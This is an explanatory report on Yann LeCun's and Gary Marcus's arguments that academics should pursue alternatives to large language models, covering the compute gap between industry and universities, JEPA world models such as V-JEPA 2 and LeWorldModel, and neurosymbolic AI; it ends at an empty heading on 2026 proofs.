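# Yann LeCun and others urging academics to pursue paradigms beyond large language models

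## What did LeCun tell students, and what reasons did he give?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, for work on neural networks. Since May 2024 he has told students who want to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others who have urged academics towards approaches they consider neglected include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols, and a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Critics reply that academics who stop working on LLMs would cede the most capable systems to the companies that build them.

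People in this debate often make two claims together. The first is that academics can add little to LLMs, because companies have the machines, the data and the staff. The second is that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, whoever works on them.

### What an LLM is and what it takes to train one

An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The finished model writes by autoregressive generation, which means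 it produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next.

The quantities are large. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, put the training text of a typical current LLM at about 20 trillion words, or 30 trillion tokens, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. He put the size of such a network at a few hundred billion parameters. A common rule of thumb turns these numbers into compute, the processing power that training consumes: about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, if all the parameters take part in every step. For 300 billion parameters that gives

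6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

An Nvidia H100, the standard graphics processing unit (GPU) for this work in 2024, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. One H100 would take more than 4,000 years, and a cluster of 100,000 would take about 16 days.

No university owns such a cluster. Stanford HAI reported in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (December 2024) that companies had over 1,000 times the compute of universities and produced models 50 times larger. In the week that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, Meta announced one of 350,000. Harvard had bought 384 the year before, and the training run sketched above would take about 11 years on them. Google's first model built on the transformer, the network design that LLMs use, cost less than $1,000 in 2017. By 2023 the company was spending almost $200 million on compute for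 Gemini Ultra. Researchers moved to the companies that had the compute. In 2011, new AI PhDs were as likely to enter academia as industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 percent went to the private sector.

Later figures also suggest a wide gap between industry and academia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Over 90% of notable AI models in 2025 came from industry, according to the United Nations University. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. It also reports that the training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that continued for two years,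 training compute would grow about 28-fold, and a university would have to multiply its budget just to keep the gap from widening. None of these sources repeats Stanford's direct comparison, so they don't give a current value for the 1,000-fold ratio, but nothing in them suggests it has shrunk.

### The remark of May 2024 and its two reasons

LeCun's advice became widely known through a remark at VivaTech, an annual technology conference in Paris, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He said that work on LLMs was "in the hands of large companies" and told the next generation of developers that "there's nothing you can bring to the table". He said they should instead build systems "that lift the limitations of LLMs". VentureBeat, which reported the remark, wrote that many users on X were puzzled and asked what these systems might be. LeCun answered that he was working on them himself and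 not on LLMs, so "technically, I'm telling you 'compete with me'". He then rephrased this as an invitation to work on the same thing, "the more the merrier". He gave no further examples, and users suggested their own, from small special-purpose language models to hardware for robots.

In a written version, quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*, LeCun limited the advice to students "interested in building the next generation of AI systems". He called LLMs useful "despite their limitations" and added that big companies were already putting in enough effort. Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Advices Students Getting Into AI Space* printed the written sentence and the spoken one as a single quotation, which makes the remark about companies look like his only reason for the advice. In the same week, LeCun told the *Financial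 Times* that LLMs would not reach human-level intelligence because they lack, among other things, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan.

Either reason could hold without the other. If LLMs do lead to human-level AI, a doctoral student with four GPUs still cannot train one at the frontier, and a company team will probably be first to test any idea that needs scale. Such a student might do well to choose another subject, but would be giving up the approach that leads to human-level AI. If LLMs are a dead end, academics could still learn a good deal about them, such as why they fail and how to make them cheaper or safer, and these findings would matter for as long as people used the models. Academics can get the hardware for some of this work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models,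 the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, used a median of four GPUs.

The two reasons also apply to different people. A shortage of chips at universities gives an engineer at OpenAI no reason to change subject, and a government could ease the shortage with money. But if LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, an engineer with 100,000 GPUs faces the same limit as a student with four. The shortage would also justify studying any topic that companies have left alone, whereas LeCun recommends world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action.

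LeCun's argument from compute could eventually apply to his own programme. In Zurich he said that anyone can train one of his group's newest world models on a single GPU, and that the main thing left to do was to scale the technique up. If scaling works, companies will presumably come to dominate world models too, and by the same reasoning students should then leave them. The argument is therefore best read as advice about timing, since academics have most to offer while an approach is still small. This fits Stanford HAI's account of the field's past, in which universities invented nearly all of the core technologies and industry later scaled them up.

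### How the advice has changed since

In February 2025 LeCun spoke to PhD students, scientists and decision makers at a conference near Paris. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* reports that he asked researchers to abandon generative models, which learn to reproduce the data itself, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. His advice on LLMs was now: "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" The only reason he gives in that report is the limits of the technology; he no longer mentions the large companies.

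LeCun has made both weaker and stronger claims about those limits. In Paris he said that training on text alone would never produce human intelligence. In a May 2025 interview, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not do it. Both statements leave open that an LLM with other kinds of data, or with extra parts, might get further. By June 2026, back at VivaTech, he was saying that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, which leaves much less room for that possibility. Evidence against the weaker versions is easier to find than evidence for the strong one, so it matters which version a critic or supporter means.

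LeCun repeated the Paris sentence almost word for word at Brown University on 1 April 2026, on a slide in red capitals. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* describes the slide, which again urged scientists to "abandon" generative models and other established methods. His advice to students in general was milder. He told them to study fundamental things with "a long shelf life", since they would almost certainly have to change jobs. In May he ended a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), with advice for PhD students. In the interview he again treated LLMs as useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and he predicted that the industry would recognise the change of paradigm by early 2027.

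The Zurich talk, which ETH put online on 1 June 2026, has the fullest version of the list. LeCun paired each method to give up with a replacement:

- In place of generative models, he recommended joint-embedding architectures, which predict an abstract representation of the data and leave out details that nobody could predict.
- Energy-based models, which score how well two things fit together, should replace probabilistic models.
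- He prefers regularisation to contrastive methods. Contrastive methods train a network by pushing it away from wrong examples; regularisation constrains the network's representations directly.
- On reinforcement learning he had softened: "I don't really mean abandon. I mean minimize its use", because it needs so many trials.

In the same talk, LeCun repeated the argument from compute, but directed it only at academics. "At least if you're in academia", he said, "you should absolutely not work on LLM", and he repeated his 2024 phrase about having nothing to bring to the table. A moment later he told anyone who wants AI for the physical world not to work on LLMs either, because of the technology's limits. He suggested that people starting a PhD work on hierarchical planning, in which a system breaks a distant goal into smaller and smaller steps, as a traveller does to get from an office in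 New York to a meeting in Paris. He said nobody has shown how to make a machine learn to do this.

At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun added an argument that was not in his 2024 remark. He described Silicon Valley as a monoculture in which every laboratory hires from the same pool of engineers and chases the same benchmarks, so none can risk trying something different. He called those who expect superintelligence from bigger LLMs "LLM pilled". If he is right about the monoculture, universities have a reason to work on alternatives that companies would leave untested, even if nobody yet knows whether LLMs have a ceiling.

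LeCun's concessions about LLMs have stayed much the same. He told the VivaTech audience that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. Iakovou adds, in *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*, that LeCun uses them himself. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they work well in mathematics and programming because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Most versions of his advice therefore apply only to people who want to build human-level AI, and not to a student who wants to make a product or study how chatbots affect schools. The exception is the Zurich sentence about academia, which has no such condition and covers every academic who works on LLMs, whatever their purpose.

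### LeCun's positions and interests

In 2024 LeCun worked for one of the large companies, Meta, which was investing heavily in Llama, its family of open-weight LLMs, whose trained parameters anyone can download. VentureBeat reported that some X users therefore suspected him of trying to stifle competition. One wrote that hearing this from the head of AI at a big company "makes me want to compete". The Decoder raised another possible motive, that LeCun was promoting his own research.

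The first suspicion doesn't fit the facts well. Meta was giving Llama away, which made it easier for students to work on LLMs, and having its best-known scientist call such models a dead end is unlikely to have helped the company. LeCun has since said that he had no technical influence on Llama, although he also says he argued vehemently inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 openly. His interest in his own research is real and goes back further. He set out his plan for a different architecture in 2022 and had worked on related ideas for years before that.

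LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. French Tech Journal reports his account that Meta had drawn its research laboratory into the short-term aims of the Llama organisation, and that there was talk of restricting publications. By December he was seeking money for a start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). It raised a billion dollars in March 2026, according to Braham's *LLMs or World Models*. The company develops world models for robots, factories and other physical systems. LeCun is its executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University. He told the Brown audience that he wanted AMI Labs to become "the main provider of intelligence systems", a goal he jokingly called modest.

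LeCun now has a direct commercial stake in the advice. Students who take up world models could join AMI Labs or produce ideas it can use, and a wider belief that LLMs have hit a wall would help it raise money. Constantin (2026) reported his criticism of xAI, a rival company, in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, with "He's also selling the alternative" in the headline. LeCun makes the same argument against the chief executives of AI companies. In *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he told Axios to ignore them because "they have a vested interest" in the power of what they sell.

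LeCun's vested interest is a good reason not to take his word, but Stanford HAI and Epoch AI counted universities' GPUs independently of him. Whether LLMs have a ceiling is harder to check, but that too depends on what LLMs can do and what world models achieve. While LeCun worked for a company that built LLMs, he was already saying they would not reach human-level intelligence, and he kept saying so after he founded a competitor, so he did not invent the view to attract investors. He is still not a neutral judge, because he has given 15 years to one approach and may well be too hard on its rival. The executives who expect human-level AI from LLMs have at least as much money at stake, so dismissing LeCun's view because of his interests would also mean dismissing theirs.

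## Why does LeCun think language models fall short, and what has the alternative achieved?

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun named three limitations of LLMs, starting with prediction. An LLM can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions, and much of the detail in a real scene, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, depends on things the camera never recorded. Researchers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun says this "doesn't work that well". He thinks this limitation is serious because so much knowledge comes through the senses. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he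 argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

The second limitation LeCun sees is that a pure LLM does not plan by searching through possible actions. People can imagine an action, predict its result and choose a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, even in an unfamiliar situation. LeCun accepts that in some systems an LLM produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, but he no longer counts these as pure LLMs.

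The third argument is about fine-tuning, the further training in which experts write example answers. Experts can cover the common questions but not all of the many rare ones, and a system that seemed brilliant may turn out to lack a basic concept when asked one of those.

LeCun's objection about prediction doesn't apply to text, as he says himself. His objection about planning is weaker against current systems that search, or that developers train on programs and proofs a computer can check. The long-tail problem would matter most for ordinary chatbots, but LeCun gives no figures for how often they fail in this way or whether the failures are becoming rarer.

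In October 2026 LeCun said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He also repeated that LLMs do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to a Chinese summary of Jo's article (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). As evidence that AI lags in the physical world, he said that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. That suggests current AI is missing something, but not that the problem is specific to LLMs, since world models haven't produced such a car either.

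### The compounding-error argument

LeCun has an older, mathematical argument, which he was already showing on slides in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one chance in 23,000.

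The arithmetic is correct, but the formula treats errors as independent and permanent. In practice the risk varies from token to token, because a few steps of a proof are hard and most of the remaining tokens are almost determined by the text before them. A model can also notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Suppose a program checks the answer after every 100 tokens and the model rewrites any faulty block. With the same 1% chance of error per token, each block comes out right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so it needs 2.7 attempts on average, and the model finishes a correct 1,000-token answer after writing about 2,700 tokens.

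This fix needs a reliable checker. Programmers and mathematicians have them, which helps explain how AI systems could produce long computer-checked proofs in 2026, but many everyday questions have none. The result also depends heavily on the error rate e. At one error in 100,000 tokens, the same answer would be right 99% of the time without any checking. The argument gives a good reason to distrust long, unchecked output from a model with a high error rate, but it doesn't establish a limit on what LLMs can do.

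### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative to generative models is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The representation it predicts is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input. Training repeats four steps:

1. The training program takes a context x and a target y from the same data. In video, x might be a clip with patches removed and y the complete clip.
2. An encoder turns x into a representation s(x) and y into a representation s(y).
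3. A predictor receives s(x), with a note of which part is missing, and outputs its guess at s(y).
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the distance between the guess and s(y).

The network never has to generate the missing pixels. If the movement of the leaves is unpredictable, the encoder can lower the prediction error by leaving that movement out of the representation while keeping the path of a thrown ball.

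This freedom to drop details also creates the main difficulty. Suppose the encoder turns every video into the pair (5, 5). The predictor then only has to output (5, 5), and the error is |5 − 5| + |5 − 5| = 0. No solution can have a lower error, yet the representation is the same for a falling cup and an empty room. Researchers call this collapse. An LLM avoids it because its target is an actual token, which the network cannot change.

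One way to discourage collapse is to compute the targets with a second encoder that changes more slowly. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) set this encoder's parameters to a running average of the main encoder's past parameters, rather than training it directly to reduce the error. The targets therefore change very little at each training step, and updates to the main encoder can't easily push them towards a constant. A constant output would still give zero error, but in practice training tends not to end there.

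Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, object that the theory behind this trick is thin, since it does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity. They use a regulariser instead, an extra term that penalises representations for bunching together:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty.

The program computes the penalty by measuring how far the spread of a batch of representations departs from a standard bell curve along each of 1,024 random directions. A constant encoder, which maps every input to the same point, receives a large penalty. The researcher has one important setting to tune, the weight λ, whereas the only earlier method that trained the whole system from raw pixels had six, so a small laboratory can do far fewer trial runs.

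### Planning with a world model

Researchers turn a JEPA into a world model by also giving the predictor an action, so that it predicts the representation that follows that action. A robot can then plan by trying out actions inside the model.

For example, a gripper might be represented only by its position on a table, in centimetres. It is at (0, 0) and the goal is (4, 2). The planner compares three plans of two moves each, measuring distance from the goal as the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. Plan A, (3, 0) then (2, 1), should end at (5, 1), a distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Plan B, (2, 1) then (2, 2), should end at (4, 3), a distance of 1. Plan C, (1, 2) then (0, 2), should end at (1, 4), a distance of 5. The planner picks B but carries out only its first move.

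Suppose the gripper slips, and the camera shows it at (1.5, 1) instead of (2, 1). The second half of plan B would leave it at (3.5, 3), a distance of 1.5 from the goal. If the system plans again from the new position, it might find the move (2, 1), which ends at (3.5, 2), 0.5 away.

Real systems work the same way with far more numbers. V-JEPA 2 describes each frame with about 360,000. To choose each action, its planner tries 800 plans in each of ten rounds, sampling each new round's plans from near the best ones in the previous round.

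Errors also compound in world models, because they look further ahead by feeding their own predictions back in. Assran and colleagues list this among the limits of their system. A new camera image after each move corrects the robot's course, much as a checker corrects an LLM's proof. LeCun's formula therefore gives no clear reason to prefer world models.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 with LeCun as a co-author, is the largest test of the idea described so far in this report. The team trained an encoder of about one billion parameters on over a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a small classifier on top. On Something-Something v2, a test where the answer usually depends on how things move, the best version named the action correctly in 77.3% of clips. A slightly lower-resolution version scored 75.3%, against 69.7% for InternVideo2,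 a rival video encoder of similar size. V-JEPA 2 also predicted what a cook would do one second later better than earlier systems did, including one built on an eight-billion-parameter LLM.

For planning, the team added a 300-million-parameter predictor and trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video, with no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded. They then gave the model images of the goal and ran it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

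They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, a video generator they adapted for planning. Each figure below for a single laboratory comes from ten trials.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
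| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 15% | 75% | not reported | 60% |
| Carry a box | 70% | 75% | not reported | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose an action and Cosmos needed four minutes, although V-JEPA 2 tried ten times as many plans per round. This is direct evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting representations reduces the computation needed for planning. The trial was small, however, with two baselines, and the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

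The robots also had help that the table doesn't show. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied images of two intermediate goals, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and switched between goals after a fixed number of steps, so the model did not have to work out that it must grasp a cup before moving it. The team also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. V-JEPA 2 can therefore plan short movements in an unfamiliar room, but it still largely lacks the longer planning that LeCun finds missing in LLMs.

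Assran and colleagues also connected their encoder to an LLM, and the combined model set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. That result supports LeCun's view of how to learn from video, but it counts against the strong form of his claim that LLMs can't be part of any path to human-level intelligence, because an LLM can evidently use a JEPA. *VL-JEPA* (2026) goes further towards replacing the LLM. Its 1.6-billion-parameter model predicts representations of text and turns them into words only when needed. It roughly matched InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL on four sets of questions about images, but both date from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform against current LLMs.

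### LeWorldModel and what a university can afford

LeWorldModel appeared in March 2026, with authors at the University of Montreal, New York University, Brown and a Samsung laboratory. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that relies on an image encoder Meta had already trained on about 124 million pictures. Much of the speedup comes from LeWorldModel using about 200 times fewer tokens to describe each frame.

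Gao and Xu (2026) report its success rates on four simulated tasks in *Fast LeWorldModel*, alongside those of DINO-WM and PLDM, the earlier method with six settings to tune.

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | PLDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 96% | 74% | 78% |
| Move a two-jointed arm to a position | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| Move a cube with a robot arm | 74% | 86% | 65% |
| Go through a door to the next room | 87% | 100% | 97% |

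The weaker result on the last task is surprising because that task is the simplest. Maes and colleagues suspect the cause is the regulariser, which pushes representations to vary in many directions, while the scene, a dot in two rooms, varies in only a few. On the cube task, DINO-WM probably benefits from an encoder that was trained on a much wider range of images.

The researchers also tested whether the model had learned any physics. When an object suddenly jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three test environments. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. The model therefore seems to track where things are more closely than how they look. But each LeWorldModel learns a single environment from 10,000 or more recorded episodes, and plans only a short way ahead.

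Work on this scale suits universities, as the follow-up studies show. Gao and Xu, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, changed the predictor so that it directly predicts the result of several actions without stepping through each one. The average success rate rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, planning time halved, and errors grew more slowly with distance.

V-JEPA 2 needed far more GPU time. Assran and colleagues estimate that training their largest model on long, high-resolution clips throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single GPU. They cut this 8.4-fold, to about seven years, by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the run. An academic with four GPUs would still need nearly two years. Harvard's 384 GPUs could do it in about a week, compared with 11 years for the LLM in the earlier estimate, but few research groups could have a whole cluster to themselves, and trial runs would take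 additional time. A university can more easily take Meta's finished encoder and train a predictor on top. Academics who followed LeCun's advice this way would still be building on a company's model, as many who study open-weight LLMs already do.

### Critics and rivals

Preventing collapse does not guarantee a useful representation. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, point out that JEPA training rewards whatever is easy to predict, which may not be what a robot needs. An unchanging background is easy to predict, while the effect of a small push is harder to learn. An encoder can therefore satisfy the regulariser by keeping its representations varied, yet still fail to capture the difference between two actions.

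They found signs of this in LeWorldModel. When they added visual noise to the block-pushing task, its success rate fell to 15.3%. They then trained a version that also had to infer which action had caused each change in its representation, and afterwards showed it slightly noisy images. That version succeeded 81.5% of the time under the same noise. The problem looks fixable, at least in simulation, and the team needed only one GPU to work on it. But the problem does weaken LeCun's case for ignoring unpredictable details, because some of them matter. For example, a robot carrying a glass needs to know that the glass might slip, even though no one can predict when.

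Other researchers still generate pixels. In *Atlas* (September 2026), World Labs presented a model that generates up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. The company says the model performs better with more compute. Such a model only has to generate a plausible future, not predict the actual one, which answers LeCun's objection for film and games. Plausibility isn't enough for a planner, since a plausible video may show a cup staying upright when the real one would fall.

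Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 works on world models in *From Generation to Simulation* and found this weakness throughout the generative ones. Objects appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different results at different times. Of the 163 papers that presented a system, only six described one that let a user query the state or physical properties of objects while it ran. Only five of the 163 used JEPA, while 100 used the two main generative methods. The survey understates LeCun's following because it concentrated on generative models and left out JEPA work without actions, but his approach is clearly a minority even among people who build world models.

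LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has so far shown more research than products. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. French Tech Journal links two projects to the company. One is LeWorldModel, although its authors list universities and Samsung as their employers. The other, HWM, stacks two world models that work at different time scales, an early attempt at the hierarchical planning LeCun recommends to PhD students.

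In October another AMI researcher, Quentin Garrido, proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reports that Garrido cited a study with a 70% success rate on robot tasks. Vision-language-action models usually start from a pretrained language model, so such a robot would combine LeCun's approach with the one he tells students to leave.

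## What is Gary Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI, and how has it fared?

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, agrees with LeCun that larger LLMs alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or logic. He bases his case on what neural networks cannot do rather than on how many GPUs universities have.

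### A network that could not copy odd numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received. As Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones, whose last digit is always 0. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen, but failed on every odd number. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a four-digit version:

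| Stage | Input | Network's output | Output of a copying rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010 | 0010 | 0010 |
| Training | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Training | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| Test, even | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Test, odd | 1111 | 1110 | 1111 |

The reason lies in how such a network learns. After each example, training changes the strength of a connection by an amount proportional to

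error × signal entering the connection.

The last input is 0 in every training example, so this product is 0 and the connections from that input keep their random starting values. The correct last output is also always 0, so the network learns to make that output 0 whatever the other digits are. Given 1111, it returns 1110.

A programmer would write the rule with a variable: for every position i, output(i) = input(i). Because i can stand for any position, the rule copies the last digit as well as the first, and would also work on a 50-digit number. People seem to learn rules of this kind early. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues played sequences such as "la ta ta" to seven-month-old infants, who then recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Marcus concluded that the mind performs operations over variables, and developed the argument in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*.

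The copying experiment exposed a weakness in the networks of the time, and Marcus found that adding units or layers did not remove it. The weakness came from giving each digit its own connections. If one connection strength w served every position, so that output(i) = w × input(i), training on the first three digits would set w to 1, and the network would copy the fourth correctly. Marcus accepts that convolution, a design LeCun pioneered for images, solves a related problem in this way. Transformers also apply the same parameters at every position, and they can copy a token from earlier in the text. The 1997 result therefore does not show that current LLMs cannot copy inputs or learn rules.

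Marcus's broader worry is that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly further away. This is hard to test on an LLM because outsiders rarely know what was in its training text. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) pointed to a two-billion-parameter model that still made many multiplication mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic records. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus returned to a 2025 paper from Apple, in which LLMs solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with few discs but failed with many.

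A short program solves the puzzle for any number of discs, so the comparison is fair on reliability. It is weaker evidence that an LLM lacks the rule, because a solver that knows the rule can still make a mistake in a long solution. With n discs the solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A solver that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the three-disc puzzle 99% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time. An LLM can also write the short program and have a computer run it, which Marcus would count as a point in his favour.

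### What Marcus asks the field to do

In 2018 Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They included its need for large amounts of data, its trouble telling causes from correlations, and the difficulty of building reliable products with it. He also wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21. Any current chatbot can use that word after one explanation, but his complaint that nobody can fully trust the answers still holds.

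His largest fear was that the field would get stuck in a "local minimum", a position that small steps cannot improve although a better one exists elsewhere. Two years later Marcus proposed a programme in four steps:

1. Researchers build hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation.
2. They add large stores of knowledge, resting on partly innate frameworks for things like space, time and cause.
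3. They develop tools for reasoning over that knowledge.
4. They build systems that form and update internal models of the objects and people around them.

Marcus told funders that networks which learn almost everything from data had been "very well-funded" and that it was time to explore other approaches "with similar vigor". He also thought that the time researchers spent improving models such as GPT-2, an early LLM, might be better spent on the fourth step. He believed universities had a cultural problem as well as a financial one, because students feared that speaking up for symbols would hurt their careers, as a young researcher at a prominent laboratory had privately written to tell him. His request is milder than LeCun's advice to leave LLMs altogether, because he did not ask anyone to abandon deep learning.

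### Three things called neurosymbolic

Whether Marcus has turned out to be right depends on the meaning of "neurosymbolic", which people use for at least three different arrangements. The last example below involves Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

| Arrangement | What the symbolic part does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in symbols | Variables, logical rules or records of objects form part of the network's own design | Logic tensor networks, which implement formal logic inside a neural network |
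| Symbolic tools | Separate software runs a program or checks a proof that the model has written | An LLM that writes a program to multiply two large numbers |
| Symbolic training | A checker marks the model's attempts during training, and the model can later work without it | A model that earns a reward for each proof Lean accepts |

The success of an LLM that calls a program is poor evidence for building symbols into the model, just as a person's use of a calculator is poor evidence that the brain contains one. The LLM itself may have no built-in symbols.

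Marcus uses the term "neurosymbolic" broadly. In 2020 he counted Google Search and AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that combined neural networks with a search tree, as hybrids. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus wrote that the cutting edge was "quietly" moving toward his position. By May 2026 companies routinely surrounded their models with harnesses, ordinary software that runs a model's code and returns the results. Marcus (2026) called this trend "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

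If "neurosymbolic" includes any LLM that uses symbolic tools, Marcus has a good case, since companies added such tools and they helped. But hardly anyone doubts that ordinary software multiplies more reliably than a neural network. Marcus's more distinctive claim was that intelligence needs symbols and knowledge in the system's own design, and connecting an LLM to tools through a harness leaves the LLM's design unchanged.

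### How AlphaGeometry divided the work

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, is a clear example of a symbolic engine and a language model sharing a task. Suppose it has to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts. If that does not produce a proof, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of the side BC. The engine then has more to work with:

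- BD = CD, because D is the midpoint.
- AB = AC, which was given.
- AD belongs to both of the smaller triangles.

The three sides of triangle ABD therefore equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. If the midpoint had not helped, the model would have added another point and the engine would have tried the proof again.

The engine alone solved 14 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the combined system solved 25. The engine did the deduction, and the network supplied the constructions, a step for which the engine had no rule. The engine had also produced the network's training data by deriving about 100 million theorems with proofs from random diagrams.

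This was strong evidence for Marcus's view at the time. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) also predicted that generative AI like ChatGPT would "soon flame out". AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, and an improved AlphaGeometry had just reached silver-medal standard together at the 2024 Olympiad, after people translated the problems into formal language.

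### The Olympiad of 2025

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Each problem requires a written proof that can run to several pages. AI had failed "spectacularly" at this task until that year, according to another Scientific American report. The new models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without Lean.

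The score rose from 28 points out of 42 to 35 without the symbolic engine, when it should have fallen if a model needed one to reason reliably over several pages. The comparison wasn't controlled, since both the models and the problems had changed. Neither company published its full training method, so a proof checker may have marked millions of attempts during training. Still, the result shows that a model can write such proofs without using a symbolic tool while solving the problems.

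### Who discovered the proofs of 2026?

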